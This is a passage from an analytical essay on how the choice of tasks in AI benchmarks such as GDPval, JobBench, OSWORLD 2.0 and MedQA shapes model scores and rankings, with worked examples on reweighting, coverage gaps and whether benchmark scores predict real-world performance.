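The study also includes only benchmarks in which a system acts step by step in an interactive environment, which excludes LegalBench's short questions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many fields with few agent tasks have plenty of simpler tests. So law mainly lacks tests in which an agent carries a matter through several stages, for instance from a client's first email to a draft agreement.

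The benchmarks concentrate on work activities that involve getting information and working with computers, and give very little attention to interacting with others. Some of this imbalance is unavoidable because nearly everything an agent does involves a computer. But interaction is part of most jobs, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that agents struggle to coordinate with others.

A larger benchmark does not necessarily cover more of the economy. The 220 GDPval tasks in the study cover 11 of O*NET's 23 job families and 24 of its 41 work activities. WebShop, where agents shop on a mock website, has 12,251 tasks but covers only 2 job families and 5 activities.

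### Why is there so much code?

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience". They think designers favour fields in which they can easily describe a task in words and verify the result. This fits the pattern well, since a program can test a bug fix but can't tell whether a client should have accepted a settlement. But they inferred this explanation from the distribution of tasks and did not ask designers about their reasons, and other explanations would fit too.

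Familiarity is one reason some tasks are more convenient to benchmark than others. People who build AI benchmarks usually write code themselves, so they can invent a programming task and judge the answer without hiring anyone, but they need a lawyer to do the same for a legal task.

Comparing tasks that are equally easy to grade helps separate familiarity from ease of grading. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) provides such a comparison across programming languages. Its search tool takes a description of a use, such as "write a function in Python", and looks for matching items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites. A language model then judges whether each result is relevant. It accepted 87% of the results for Python, 74% for C++, 29% for Java and 10% for Go.

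These differences may exist because most AI researchers use Python every day. Ease of grading can't explain them, since a program can check a Java or Go function as easily as a Python one. A shortage of public code can't either, since companies and volunteers have published a great deal of Java.

This is only moderate evidence for familiarity. The high figure for C++ fits that explanation less well. Habit could also produce the same pattern, because teams that extend a Python benchmark usually write more Python. The relevance judgements are also rough. Diddee and colleagues' raters often disagreed about how relevant a search result was.

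Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler's figures also complicate the explanation based on grading. Computing had the smallest share of tasks that a text-only exam could test. If that kind of convenience had determined which fields were tested, there would be more tests of finance than of code. But their count excluded tools, and many computing tasks need only a command line and Python, which a developer can set up in minutes, while imitating a bank's loan system might take the same developer months. Convenience therefore depends partly on who is building the test.

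The supply of data matters too. Open software projects often publish a description of a problem, the code that fixed it and tests that confirm the fix, which a benchmark designer can turn into a task with little extra work. Law firms publish nothing similar. Finally, AI companies sell coding tools, so they would have reason to test coding even if it were hard to grade.

Nobody has yet measured how much each of these causes contributes, so designers can't tell whether to focus on writing better rubrics for legal work, which would make grading easier, or on adding lawyers to benchmark teams that don't know the field. GDPval doesn't separate the two causes, because OpenAI used professionals both to write the tasks and to grade the results.

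### Public benchmarks and the work of a bank

Gaps also appear when someone starts from the needs of one industry. Hudson (2026) did this at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*. He matched 452 public benchmarks with model scores available in June 2026 to O*NET's 41 work activities, then linked those activities to 38 areas of banking, such as payments and customer management.

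Only 24 of the 41 activities had any benchmark. Several of the other 17 are physical, such as operating vehicles, and a bank can ignore most of those. But the 17 also include coaching, staffing, negotiating and resolving conflicts, all of which banks need. Processing information had more than 300 benchmarks, and so did making decisions and solving problems.

Wang and colleagues used the same list of 41 activities as Hudson and found tasks for 35 of them, with fewer than a tenth as many benchmarks. The two results are compatible because Hudson assigned whole benchmarks to activities, while Wang and colleagues matched individual tasks and accepted every activity that seemed relevant. Wang and colleagues also included two benchmarks of social interaction and two of physical work. Coverage figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even if both use O*NET.

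An activity can also count as covered on weak evidence. One of Hudson's 24 activities is evaluating information to determine compliance with standards, and tests of factual recall count towards its coverage. A model could do well on such a test without knowing any banking rules. Hudson notes that few widely used benchmarks cover compliance reasoning, financial-crime investigation or Australian regulation, and advises banks to rely on internal tests for this work.

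His method of combining scores also favours tests that are already popular. Each benchmark gets a weight:

weight = separation × reporting × recency

Separation is how far apart the best models score, reporting is the share of recent models that have a published score, and recency is how new those models are. Each runs from 0 to 1. In Hudson's example, a benchmark with 0.9 for separation, 0.2 for reporting and 0.3 for recency gets a weight of only 0.054. Such a benchmark could easily be a good compliance test that few developers have run.

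The rule makes sense for comparing many models, because a score reported for only a few models can't be used to rank the rest. But developers have little reason to run a test that hardly anyone reports, so an activity may stay neglected even after someone builds a test for it. Hudson acknowledges this problem for specialised financial tests.

### What better tasks cost

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, describes an attempt to find more realistic tasks. The benchmark has 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from several applications, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The team found that complete professional workflows are rarely public, because they often involve sensitive data or a company's own software. Public material consists mostly of beginners' tutorials and isolated problems. The team tried four ways of collecting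 tasks:

- Interviews with practitioners produced high-quality candidates but were expensive to scale.
- Questionnaires were quick to send out but produced few usable tasks. Respondents struggled to judge how complex a task should be, and they rarely supplied missing details afterwards.
- Language models produced many proposals quickly, but with unrealistic files, unrelated steps and loopholes in the grading.
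- Trained annotators produced about 90% of the final tasks. They learned about a field from YouTube tutorials, official documentation and the software itself, then drafted tasks based on online discussions, tutorials and their own work.

The annotators' tasks may be very good, but an annotator who learned accounting software from videos may not know which reports accountants dread every month. Practitioners could have supplied that knowledge in the interviews, but the team used those for only a small part of the benchmark.

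More than 40% of the tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* come from two of its seven domains: research and education, and creative production. This is further, though weak, evidence that familiarity influences task selection, since we would expect a similar concentration if annotators drew on their own work and on video tutorials.

Realistic tasks must still be gradable. XLANG Lab wrote an average of 27 checkpoints per task and had two people complete each task to test the grading. If a task allowed too many valid results to check, the lab narrowed the instructions or dropped the task. JobBench sets a similar condition for each duty.

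Long tasks are also expensive to run. The most successful setup, which used Claude Opus 4.8, cost about $72 per task, or about $7,800 for all 108 tasks. GPT-5.5 cost about $25.50 per task, or $2,750 in total.

### The case for convenient tests

These costs are a good reason to choose convenient tasks. Hudson used published results to compare 288 models without running any of them. Testing all of those models on OSWORLD 2.0 would cost about $790,000 if each cost as much to test as GPT-5.5. Many are smaller and would cost less, but new models appear every month.

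Hudson gives further reasons why a bank can't easily rely on its own tests. Before the bank can send internal material to a model, it has to assess the supplier, check security and agree on how the supplier will handle the data. It may not even have a contract with the supplier. Staff then have to write questions that distinguish between the best models, and revise them whenever products or regulations change. A newer model may be out by the time they finish.

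Cheap tests also make it easier to follow progress. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler gave the same exams to 13 models and excluded one that rarely attempted them. Of the other 12, those released in 2024 averaged 40.5%, and those released in 2025 averaged 66.5%. A program applies the same standard to every answer, whereas human graders may become stricter or more lenient. The researchers would also have had to pay human graders again for each new model.

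Wang and colleagues criticise the focus on convenient fields but accept that it has helped researchers improve their methods quickly. A team that changes how an agent plans its work can find out within hours whether the agent now fixes more bugs. If the team had to wait weeks for lawyers to mark memos, it would try far fewer ideas.

The savings justify running convenient tests often, but not treating the results as a measure of a whole field. Hudson similarly recommends that his bank use public scores to make a shortlist, then a purpose-built test to make the final choice.

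The invented legal department could do the same. Its 200 short questions take almost no effort to mark, but a lawyer might need half an hour for each of the 20 memos, or 10 hours per model. Marking every memo from 30 models would take 300 hours. If the department first used the short questions to cut the list to three models, marking their memos would take 30 hours. However, the model that writes the best memos might do poorly on the short questions and never reach the final three. To reduce that risk, the department could first mark three memos from each of the 30 models, which would take 45 hours.

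## How much can task selection change a score or a ranking?

Leaving tasks out of a benchmark distorts a model's score when the remaining tasks include too much of the work that the model does unusually well or badly. If the model does equally well on every kind of work in the field, any mix of tasks gives the same average.

### The error in an average score

Suppose a field's work divides into several types of task. Each type has a share q of the benchmark and a share r of the real work, and p is the model's success rate on it. The benchmark score is the sum of q × p over all types, and average success in real work is the sum of r × p. Subtracting the second from the first gives the selection error:

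error = sum of (q − r) × p over all types

In a hypothetical accounting office, staff extract figures from documents, draft letters to clients and reconcile conflicting records. The designers of a benchmark for this work found plenty of data for extraction but little for reconciliation.

| Task type | Share of benchmark (q) | Share of real work (r) | Model A's success rate | Model B's success rate |
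|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Drafting | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reconciling records | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Average on the benchmark** | | | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| **Average in real work** | | | 0.51 | 0.59 |

For model A, the error is (0.5 × 0.9) − (0.1 × 0.6) − (0.4 × 0.3), or 0.27. For model B, it is 0.14. The benchmark overstates both models' success, but it overstates A's by enough to rank A first even though B does better in the office.

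The error can't be larger than the misplaced share of the benchmark's weight times the gap between the model's best and worst success rates. Here, half of the weight would have to move from extraction to the other two task types to match the real work, so the limit is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30, for model A and 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15, for model B. A model with similar success rates across task types will therefore have a fairly small selection error, whatever the mix.

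The office can choose between the models without knowing the exact share of its work that each task makes up. Model A scores 0.1 higher on extraction and 0.2 lower on reconciliation, and the two models score the same on drafting. A is therefore the better choice only if extraction is more than twice as common as reconciliation, and most accountants could say whether it is.

The formula holds only if each type's test items are as hard as the real tasks of that type. Using benchmark records that are tidier than the office's introduces a second error. For example, if model A's real success rate at reconciliation is 0.2 instead of 0.3, its average in real work falls by another 0.05, to 0.46.

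### What uncovered work does to a claim

Many benchmarks have no items for some parts of the job. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on tasks that correctly represent 40% of a job. Those tasks contribute 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, to its overall success rate. The other 60% could add anything from 0 to 0.60, so the overall rate lies between 0.32 and 0.92.

Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the missing work. If practitioners have good reason to think that the model would succeed on 40% to 80% of it, the range shrinks to between 0.56 and 0.80. Reporting the original 0.8 as the model's success rate on the whole job assumes that it succeeds on 80% of the missing work, the highest rate in the assumed range.

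Leaving work out of a benchmark also makes comparisons between models less reliable. If a second model scores 0.7 on the same tasks, the first model's lead on them adds only 0.04 to its score for the whole job. The second model would overtake it if it scored about 7 percentage points higher on the missing 60%.

The 40% in this example is a share of the work itself, such as working hours. Coverage figures based on O*NET can't be used instead, because they only count entries in a list. For example, GDPval's public tasks cover nearly half of O*NET's job families, but some job families employ far more people than others.

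### What happens when researchers change the tasks

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) recalculated the results of existing benchmarks with some tasks left out. One was SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks that was then a standard test. They ranked 55 models on each of the 70 possible combinations of four tasks. Six different models came first in at least one combination, and the top three places came out in almost 60 different orders.

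They found a similar pattern on Long Range Arena, a test for models that read long inputs. The model with the best average did not come first on any of the five tasks they ranked separately. It fell to third place when they left out one task, which involves nested lists of operations.

These results are dramatic partly because the change was large. Keeping only four of eight equally weighted tasks misplaces half of the weight, as in the accounting example. The models' scores were also probably close, since many of the 55 models were variants of a single design.

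A smaller change to the task selection has much less effect. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) ranks training datasets by how well models trained on them do on 11 equally weighted tasks. When one task was left out, the new rankings had a Spearman correlation with the original of between 0.900 and 1.000, with a median of 1.000, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The order changed mainly in the middle, where three datasets had similar averages.

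Realistic differences in subject mix seem to fall between these cases. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) pooled questions from dozens of benchmarks and repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 in four ways. One was random, one was balanced by subject, and two copied the mix of well-known general tests. Across the four mixes, the scores of 15 models moved by an average of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean.

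All four mixes cover a broad range of subjects, so comparing them probably understates the effect of leaving part of a field out of a benchmark. When the researchers compared single subject areas, 31 of the 105 pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on science and on "art and sports".

They also built a test for an imagined legal chatbot. On that test, Qwen3-30B replaced the larger Qwen3-Next-80B in first place, and Qwen3-32B fell from third to outside the top five. However, the legal test also required reasoning and free-form answers, so the change of subject may not explain the new ranking.

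The choice of individual items can decide which of two nearly tied models ranks higher, even when the mix of subjects stays the same. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for items that favour one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, over others of similar ability. They kept the half of each benchmark with the least favouritism and weighted it to preserve the original mix of subjects and difficulty. For comparison, they drew random halves with the same mix.

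The overall rankings barely changed. Across five benchmarks, only 2.5% to 4.2% of the pairs of models from different families swapped places. But among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, many more did:

| Benchmark | Close pairs that swapped, low-favouritism half | Close pairs that swapped, typical random half |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
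| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, then, a lead of less than a point survived about half the time. The last column, which matters just as much for benchmark designers, shows that even a random half, with no change in subject or difficulty, reversed between a ninth and a third of the close pairs. A high correlation between two rankings can hide these reversals, because most pairs of models are far apart and were never likely to swap.

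Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks, so the choice of tasks can matter more. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compares ways to shorten a benchmark while preserving its ranking of agents. Random selection gave correlations with the full ranking as low as 0.54. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty worked best, with an average correlation of 0.94 and a minimum of 0.87. Including hard tasks in their original proportion lowered the correlation, presumably because a task that every agent fails doesn't help rank them.

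Designers who want to rank models with a short test should choose different tasks from designers who want a representative test. A correlation of 0.94 only means that the short test reproduces the full benchmark's ranking, including any error from how the full benchmark's tasks were selected.

### The same models on GDPval and JobBench

GDPval and JobBench both test agents on professional work, but GDPval's designers chose occupations by economic value, while JobBench's designers started from the duties workers want to delegate. In Li and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.3-Codex scores 70.9 on GDPval and 33.7 on JobBench, and GPT-5.4 scores 83.0 on GDPval and 38.9 on JobBench.

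Meta published a more recent comparison of four models in September 2026. eesel AI's *Meta Muse Spark 1.3* reproduces the scores, which come from GDPval-AA v2, a version of GDPval that gives models an Elo rating, as in chess, instead of a percentage.

| Model | GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | JobBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1824 | 65.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1754 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1710 | 45.4 |
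| Muse Spark 1.2 | 1615 | 61.6 |

Five of the six pairs of models are in the same order on both benchmarks, but the sixth shows a large reversal. GPT-5.6 Sol trails Muse Spark 1.2 by 16 points on JobBench but leads it by 95 points on the other benchmark, which on the usual Elo scale means it should win about 63% of their comparisons. Meta chose which benchmarks to publish and has an interest in how its own models look. The effort settings also differ, as Meta's *Muse Spark* lists Muse Spark 1.2 at "xhigh" and the other three at "max".

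The scores don't show that agents are good at work that employers pay for and bad at work that people want to hand over, because the benchmarks differ in at least four other ways.

Task difficulty has the clearest effect on scores. The published JobBench scores come from a main set of 65 tasks, and the other 65 form an easier set. Models score 26 to 31 points higher on the easier set, which would put GPT-5.4 between about 65 and 70. Li and colleagues drew both sets from duties that workers want to delegate, so worker preference can't explain the difference in scores.

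GDPval and JobBench also differ in their source material. Patwardhan and colleagues give the model the full context of each GDPval task in the instructions, and found that performance falls when they supply less context. In JobBench's main set, files may contradict each other and some evidence is only on the web, so an agent has to work out which sources to trust before it can start on the report.

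The grading isn't comparable either. In the original GDPval, an expert compares the model's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. On JobBench, another language model checks the work against rubrics, and the work earns a rubric's points only if it meets every criterion. An agent that meets each of five criteria 90% of the time, independently of the others, would earn the points only 59% of the time. A professional who makes occasional mistakes would lose points in the same way, but a model that makes similar mistakes could still tie with that professional on GDPval.

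An agent's score also depends on the software that lets the model open files and run commands, often called a scaffold. Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, where it scored 38.9, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, where it scored 36.7. When they ran both models on the same tasks in a third program, OpenClaw, Opus led 36.6 to 33.1. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) argues more generally that the order on an agent leaderboard can depend on whether differences between scaffolds and tasks count as part of a model's ability or as measurement error.

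Scores can fall steeply even when the occupations stay the same. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI, has extended GDPval with new tasks for the same 44 occupations:

| Model | Original public tasks | Mercor's extended set |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
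| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

Fable 5 moves from last to first, and six of the ten model pairs change order. Scores may drop because models saw the public tasks in training or because the new tasks are harder. Drops of 13 to 27 points can therefore occur without any switch to worker-preferred duties.

### How to isolate the effect of selection

To measure what worker preference itself contributes, researchers would need to build all the tasks in the same way and select among them afterwards. One possible experiment would go like this:

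1. Take 200 duties from WORKBank, which already has workers' delegation ratings, and estimate each duty's economic value from wages and time spent.
2. Have practitioners who haven't seen the ratings write three tasks for each duty, with the same rules for files, instructions and rubrics.
3. Have other practitioners complete the tasks, and record how long they take.
4. Run the same models on all 600 tasks, with the same scaffold and graders.
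5. Calculate scores for the 50 duties that workers most want to delegate, for the 50 with the highest economic value, and for many random sets of 50.

The random sets would show how much scores and rankings vary by chance, as in Zheng and Yang's study. If the delegation set's results fall well outside that range, its selection rule has affected them.

Difficulty may be part of the effect of task selection. If workers mostly want to delegate tedious but simple duties, asking them to choose the tasks will produce an easier test. The researchers should therefore report the raw difference first, then compare tasks that took people about equally long. They shouldn't match tasks by how often models succeed, because that would remove the difference they are trying to measure.

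Running the models would cost far less than writing 600 good tasks and paying people to complete them. Li and colleagues paid $44 to run GPT-5.5 on JobBench's main set and $210 to run Claude Opus 4.7. At those rates, running 600 tasks would cost about $400 to $1,900 per model.

### Can weights correct the mix?

If a benchmark has the right types of task in the wrong proportions, its users can reweight the scores by multiplying the success rate on each type by that type's share of the real work and adding the results. This changes model A's score from 0.78 to 0.51 without any new test items.

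JobBench's website gives scores by occupation, so a reader can do this with real results. Suppose an engineering firm does 50% engineering, 30% management and 20% office support. The table applies these weights to the group averages that Li and colleagues publish:

| Model | Engineering (50%) | Management (30%) | Office support (20%) | Published overall score | Firm's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
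| GPT-5.4 | 31 | 23 | 46 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 | 30 | 41 | 36.9 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 29 | 41 | 36.7 | 36.9 |

The firm's ranking is the exact reverse of the published one. But Opus's lead over Sonnet in engineering depends on how the scores are weighted, which is a less visible choice. Opus leads on the website, which seems to count each engineering occupation equally. In the JobBench paper, which appears to count each task equally, Sonnet leads in engineering by 41.1 to 38.8. GPT-5.4 comes last for the firm with either set of averages, so its position is more reliable.

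O*NET's frequency categories shouldn't be used directly as weights, because they aren't proportional to how often a task is done. A daily task is in category 5 and a yearly one is in category 1, but a person does the daily task about 250 times as often in a working year. Weighting by actual counts can also mislead, because it ignores how long each task takes. A reporter might spend 33 hours a year checking 1,000 names, at two minutes each, and 100 hours on a single investigation. Weighting by frequency makes the name checks 1,000 times as important as the investigation, while weighting by time makes them a third as important.

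Weights based on importance can also make an activity look minor because the total is divided among many activities. To estimate how much each of O*NET's 41 work activities matters in the American economy, Wang and colleagues multiply the number of people in each occupation by the activity's importance there, then add up the results. By this measure, getting information and working with computers, which agent benchmarks focus on, together account for less than 5% of employment. Any two of 41 equally important activities would account for 4.9%, so the figure is better evidence that benchmarks are lopsided than that these two activities are minor.

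Reweighting also makes scores noisier if it gives heavy weight to a few items. Suppose the accounting benchmark has 100 items, only 10 of which involve reconciliation. The standard error of model A's score is 3.6 points before reweighting and 8.0 points after, because half of the new score depends on those 10 items. Model B's real advantage is 8 points, so this benchmark could easily fail to show it. With 100 reconciliation items, the standard error would be about 4 points. The engineering firm has the same problem, since JobBench's main set averages fewer than two tasks per occupation.

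Weighting cannot make up for a task type that has no items. Zheng and Yang's method keeps k of the n items in a group and gives each a weight of n ÷ k, so that the group still counts for as much as before. If k is zero, there are no items to weight, and n ÷ k is undefined.

In practice, users often spread the missing weight over the remaining types. If the accounting benchmark had no reconciliation items, extraction would get a weight of 0.4 and drafting 0.6, in proportion to their real shares of 0.2 and 0.3. Model A would score 0.72 and model B 0.68, so the reweighted benchmark would still rank the wrong model first. The office could conclude only that A's overall success lies between 0.36 and 0.86 and B's between 0.34 and 0.84. It would learn more from adding even ten reconciliation tasks than from any choice of weights.

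## Do practical tasks make scores a better guide to real work?

Suppose all the lawyers in the invented legal department rate the memo task, advising whether to sign a supply contract, 5 out of 5 for usefulness. A model's score on it can still be a poor guide to how its memos will turn out in the office. For the score to be a good guide, three things have to be true:

- The task is one that practitioners really do and care about.
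- The model does it under conditions like those at work, with similar documents, instructions and chances to ask questions.
- The grader checks what matters to the people who will use the result.

A practicality rating is mainly evidence that a task is useful in real work. Lawyers who give a memo-writing task a 5 are probably picturing a memo they wrote after a phone call with a purchasing manager. If the test replaces the call with a tidy summary of the deal, and the grading program only checks for the notice period, the lawyers' rating is still right, but a legal department can learn little from the score about how well the model would write such memos.

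*Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on jobs, argues that SWE-bench, the predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro, works because practising engineers recognise its tasks as genuine, and that benchmarks for other occupations should meet the same standard. Recognition by engineers is a good reason to include a task, but it doesn't establish criterion validity, which is whether scores predict anything outside the test. Establishing that requires an outside measurement.

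### Exam scores and real patients

Medicine has one of the few such measurements. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. In 60% of them, researchers tested models on public benchmarks made from medical exams. The most common was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the American licensing exam.

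To find out whether MedQA scores predict performance on real cases, the team took the correct answer to each question, which was either a drug or a diagnosis. They then searched the records of a large academic medical centre for 10 doctors' notes with that drug or diagnosis in the "Assessment and Plan" section. Each exam question thus had 10 real cases that called for the same piece of medical knowledge. The table shows how often seven models were right:

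| Model | Exam questions | Real cases | Real cases after a correct exam answer | Real cases after a wrong exam answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

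The last column follows from the other three if they all cover the same questions, but it is not in the paper. For example, PMY MedLlama's figure is 36% overall and 45% on three quarters of the cases, so it must be about 9% on the rest.

Alaa and colleagues compare each model's accuracy on cases that match a correctly answered exam question (third column of figures) with its overall accuracy (second column). Accuracy on the matching cases is only 1 to 14 points higher, and they conclude that the exam is a weak predictor. This comparison understates the link, because overall accuracy already includes the cases that follow a correct answer. For four of the seven models, accuracy is at least 27 points higher after a correct answer than after a wrong one (last column), so a correct answer is a fairly useful sign that these models can handle a similar patient.

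The exam is a much worse guide to which model to choose. Across the seven models, the correlation between exam score and accuracy on real cases is −0.06, practically zero. The model with the best exam score tied for fourth on the real cases, while Llama 3 came first on them after placing second to last on the exam.

GPT-4 makes the comparison look worse than it should, because it often didn't answer the real cases. But even without GPT-4, the correlation is only 0.18. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, and all of them are now old.

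The study also doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the choice of tasks. MedQA favours diagnosis over treatment, but its conditions also differ from those of real work. It offers a list of possible answers, which a doctor doesn't have, and every model did worse when the list was longer. The patients' notes mentioned far more medical concepts than the exam questions did, many of them irrelevant to the decision. A designer could replace every exam question with one that doctors consider more practical, and still have a poor predictor if the new questions also listed possible answers and left out most irrelevant information.

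### Better questions did not predict better

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 open-weight models from six families on four well-known common-sense benchmarks, which ask, for example, how an everyday scene is likely to continue. They also tested the models on versions of these benchmarks that researchers had revised by removing or rewording questions to fix known faults. Gevers and Daelemans had produced one of these versions in earlier work. They then checked whether the scores predicted results on eight other tasks that require common sense, such as working out what a character wrongly believes, spotting an impossible event in a story or recognising sarcasm.

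A model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on one of the eight tasks by an average of six places. Randomly shuffling the 23 models would give an average difference of 7.7 places, so the benchmark rankings predicted the task rankings only slightly better than chance. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task had, on average, at most about one model in common.

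Results varied widely around the average. Predictions were good for two of the eight tasks, the one about false beliefs and the one about impossible events (TRIP). On these two, commonsense scores also helped predict the results of model families that the researchers had left out when fitting the prediction. On false beliefs, model size and three general tests predicted a new family's accuracy worse than guessing the average. With commonsense scores added, the prediction explained 48% of the variation. Commonsense scores did not help predict new families' results on sarcasm or reading emotions.

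The revised benchmarks are the most relevant to task selection, because people had improved their questions by a reasonable standard. For three of the four, the revision made no reliable difference to prediction. The fourth rewrote the questions in WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The original's rank correlation with the false-belief task was 0.88, and the revision's was 0.35. Faulty questions are still worth fixing, but a designer can't assume that cleaning up questions or making them more practical will also improve prediction.

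When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, family and general test scores, none of the correlations remained statistically significant. This fits with *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), which found that the "capabilities" researchers extract from benchmark scores are often little more than a measure of model size. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so a practical legal benchmark could predict results in a law firm quite well without measuring anything specific to law. A general test might predict them equally well.

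The evidence has two weaknesses. Some of the eight tasks have very few questions. On one with only 31, chance alone can easily move a score by 9 points, which would hide a moderate relationship. The eight tasks are also academic datasets, so the study measures whether scores on one kind of test predict scores on another.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) gets a little closer to real work by comparing models on requests that people had sent to chatbots and on invented requests for the same O*NET work activities. Across the 20 activities with both kinds of request, the two rankings of models had an average correlation of 0.67, so invented tasks are a decent but imperfect substitute for real requests. However, a language model graded the answers in both cases, and nobody recorded whether the answers to real requests were useful to the people who sent them.

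### The same task under working conditions

GDPval's tasks come from professionals' own work and have high ratings for representativeness, so they do well on the first condition. But Patwardhan and colleagues say the benchmark leaves out manual labour, as well as tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge (what people know from experience but nobody has written down), access to personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people.

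A single assignment can involve all four. A reporter investigating a hospital may phone a nurse, read patients' letters, search the newspaper's internal archive and know from experience which official tends to exaggerate. A GDPval task could supply the reporter's notes and ask for the article, but the score would not measure how well a model would have gathered those notes.

The remaining tasks are also more clearly specified than most requests at work. To see how much this matters, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length on average by removing details such as where to find particular figures in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Experts graded GPT-5's work, and it did worse with the shorter instructions than with the full ones, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

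The experiment is useful evidence because the tasks stayed the same, so a lawyer or reporter would have had no reason to rate their practical value differently. It is limited to one model and an earlier version of the public tasks, so the scores can't be compared with GDPval's main results. It may also exaggerate the problem, because an employee who gets a vague request can ask what the boss wants, but GPT-5 had to guess the format.

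The time that people spend checking the work is another condition that affects what a score is worth. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who asks a model for a deliverable, reviews it and does the whole job alone if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time

where w is the model's win rate, meaning how often graders prefer its work to a professional's. On GDPval's public tasks, the job takes a professional 404 minutes on average and the review takes 109. GPT-5 has a win rate of 39% and needs about 4.5 minutes, so the expected time is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. GPT-4o wins only 12.5% of the time. Using it would take about 464 minutes, an hour longer than working without it.

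With these averages, a model saves time only if its win rate is above roughly 28%. In a job where checking takes half as long as doing the work, it would need more than 50%. A model with the same score can therefore save time in one office and add time in another. These figures are calculated from averages, since the team did not time anyone working this way. They also count a usable but slightly worse deliverable as a complete failure, which makes the models look less helpful than they might be.

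In the largest study of how conditions change results, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 members of the public in Britain. (Bean also led the separate review of 445 benchmarks.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

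When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better than these users, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, and their users did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

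The conversations show where the knowledge got lost:

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop occurred partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The second drop occurred because the models typically suggested about two conditions, only a third of all suggestions were correct, and users were not good at picking the right one. Command R+ had the worst results alone and the best in conversation, but the differences in conversation are small enough to be due to chance.

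The researchers also checked whether two tests without human participants would have predicted these results. The first used 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models' accuracy on those questions was largely unrelated to how well users did, and in several cases the models scored above 80% where users scored below 20%. The second test replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

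Doctors would probably consider the ten scenarios practical, since deciding whether a headache is an emergency is a common and important problem. But choosing practical scenarios did little to make the scores a better guide to real use when the test gave the model a complete description of the case. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. The participants were also imagining an illness and may have been less careful than someone with a real headache. Still, a benchmark for this use has to include the conversation, and simulated users were a poor substitute for real ones.

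### What the grader checks

A test with a realistic task and conditions can still give full marks to bad work. Hua and colleagues found this in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. In its "Integration" tasks, the model has to connect several business or cloud services, and a program tests the result.

Their proposal is that designers publish a short record with four fields for each benchmark. Here is the record for one APEX-SWE task, in which the model writes a script that uploads a list of users to cloud storage:

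| Field | Question | Entry for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | Which work does the task stand for? | carrying out a set procedure; keeping records |
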